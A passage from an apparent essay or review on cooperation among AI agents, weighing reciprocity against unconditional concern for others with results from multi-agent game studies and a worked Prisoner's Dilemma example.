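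The conditions an agent faces can also change without anyone modifying the agent. Piche and colleagues mention small code-hosting websites that went down because many automated crawlers were competing to download training data from them. A crawler that fetches pages as fast as it can may do little harm alone but can help overload a site when many others arrive. Similarly, Gemini's fixed payments were usually no longer enough once Qwen took one of the six places. Settling for a habit is reasonable when failures do little damage and someone keeps checking that the conditions still match the test.

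### Reciprocity or unconditional concern

Reciprocity, even if purely self-interested, may also be safer than unconditional concern for others. Piche and colleagues argue that other rational agents will exploit an agent that always cooperates, and in Trust-and-Split, greedy agents did exploit agents trained on summed rewards. An agent that keeps giving also rewards greedy behavior, which could encourage more of it.

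Tewolde and colleagues found some support for this when they simulated populations in which models that earned more became more common. In single games, selection removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and the average payoff fell from 0.072 to 0.021. In repeated games with the same co-players, selection raised the average payoff from 0.587 to 0.992. Among these six models, only conditional cooperation could survive competition.

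However, reciprocity works only if players expect to meet again and can tell who defected. In the games that Willis and colleagues studied, players saw only how many others had cooperated, not which ones. When simulated users copied the strategies of those who earned more, larger groups ended up mostly selfish, with low total payoffs. A player who reciprocates only out of self-interest also has no reason to cooperate with someone who can never retaliate.

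Strict reciprocity also works badly when agents make mistakes. Suppose two agents in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, each copy the other's last move. After one accidental defection, they take turns defecting, and each averages 2 points per round instead of 3. Hausladen and colleagues found that Switchers' brief defections often reverse by themselves, so a more patient partner could avoid a breakdown in cooperation.

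An agent that cares about others need not always cooperate, though. In the same game, each player who cooperates adds 2 to the joint payoff. Suppose an agent with w = 1 meets a partner that always defects but would switch to cooperating for good after k rounds of punishment. Punishing lowers the joint payoff by 2 in each of those k rounds and raises it by 2 in every round after that. The caring agent should therefore punish if more than k rounds will remain afterwards. For much of the game, it could behave exactly like a self-interested reciprocator. The two would differ in a final round with a partner that is still defecting. Punishment can no longer change anything then, so the caring agent should cooperate, while the selfish one should defect.
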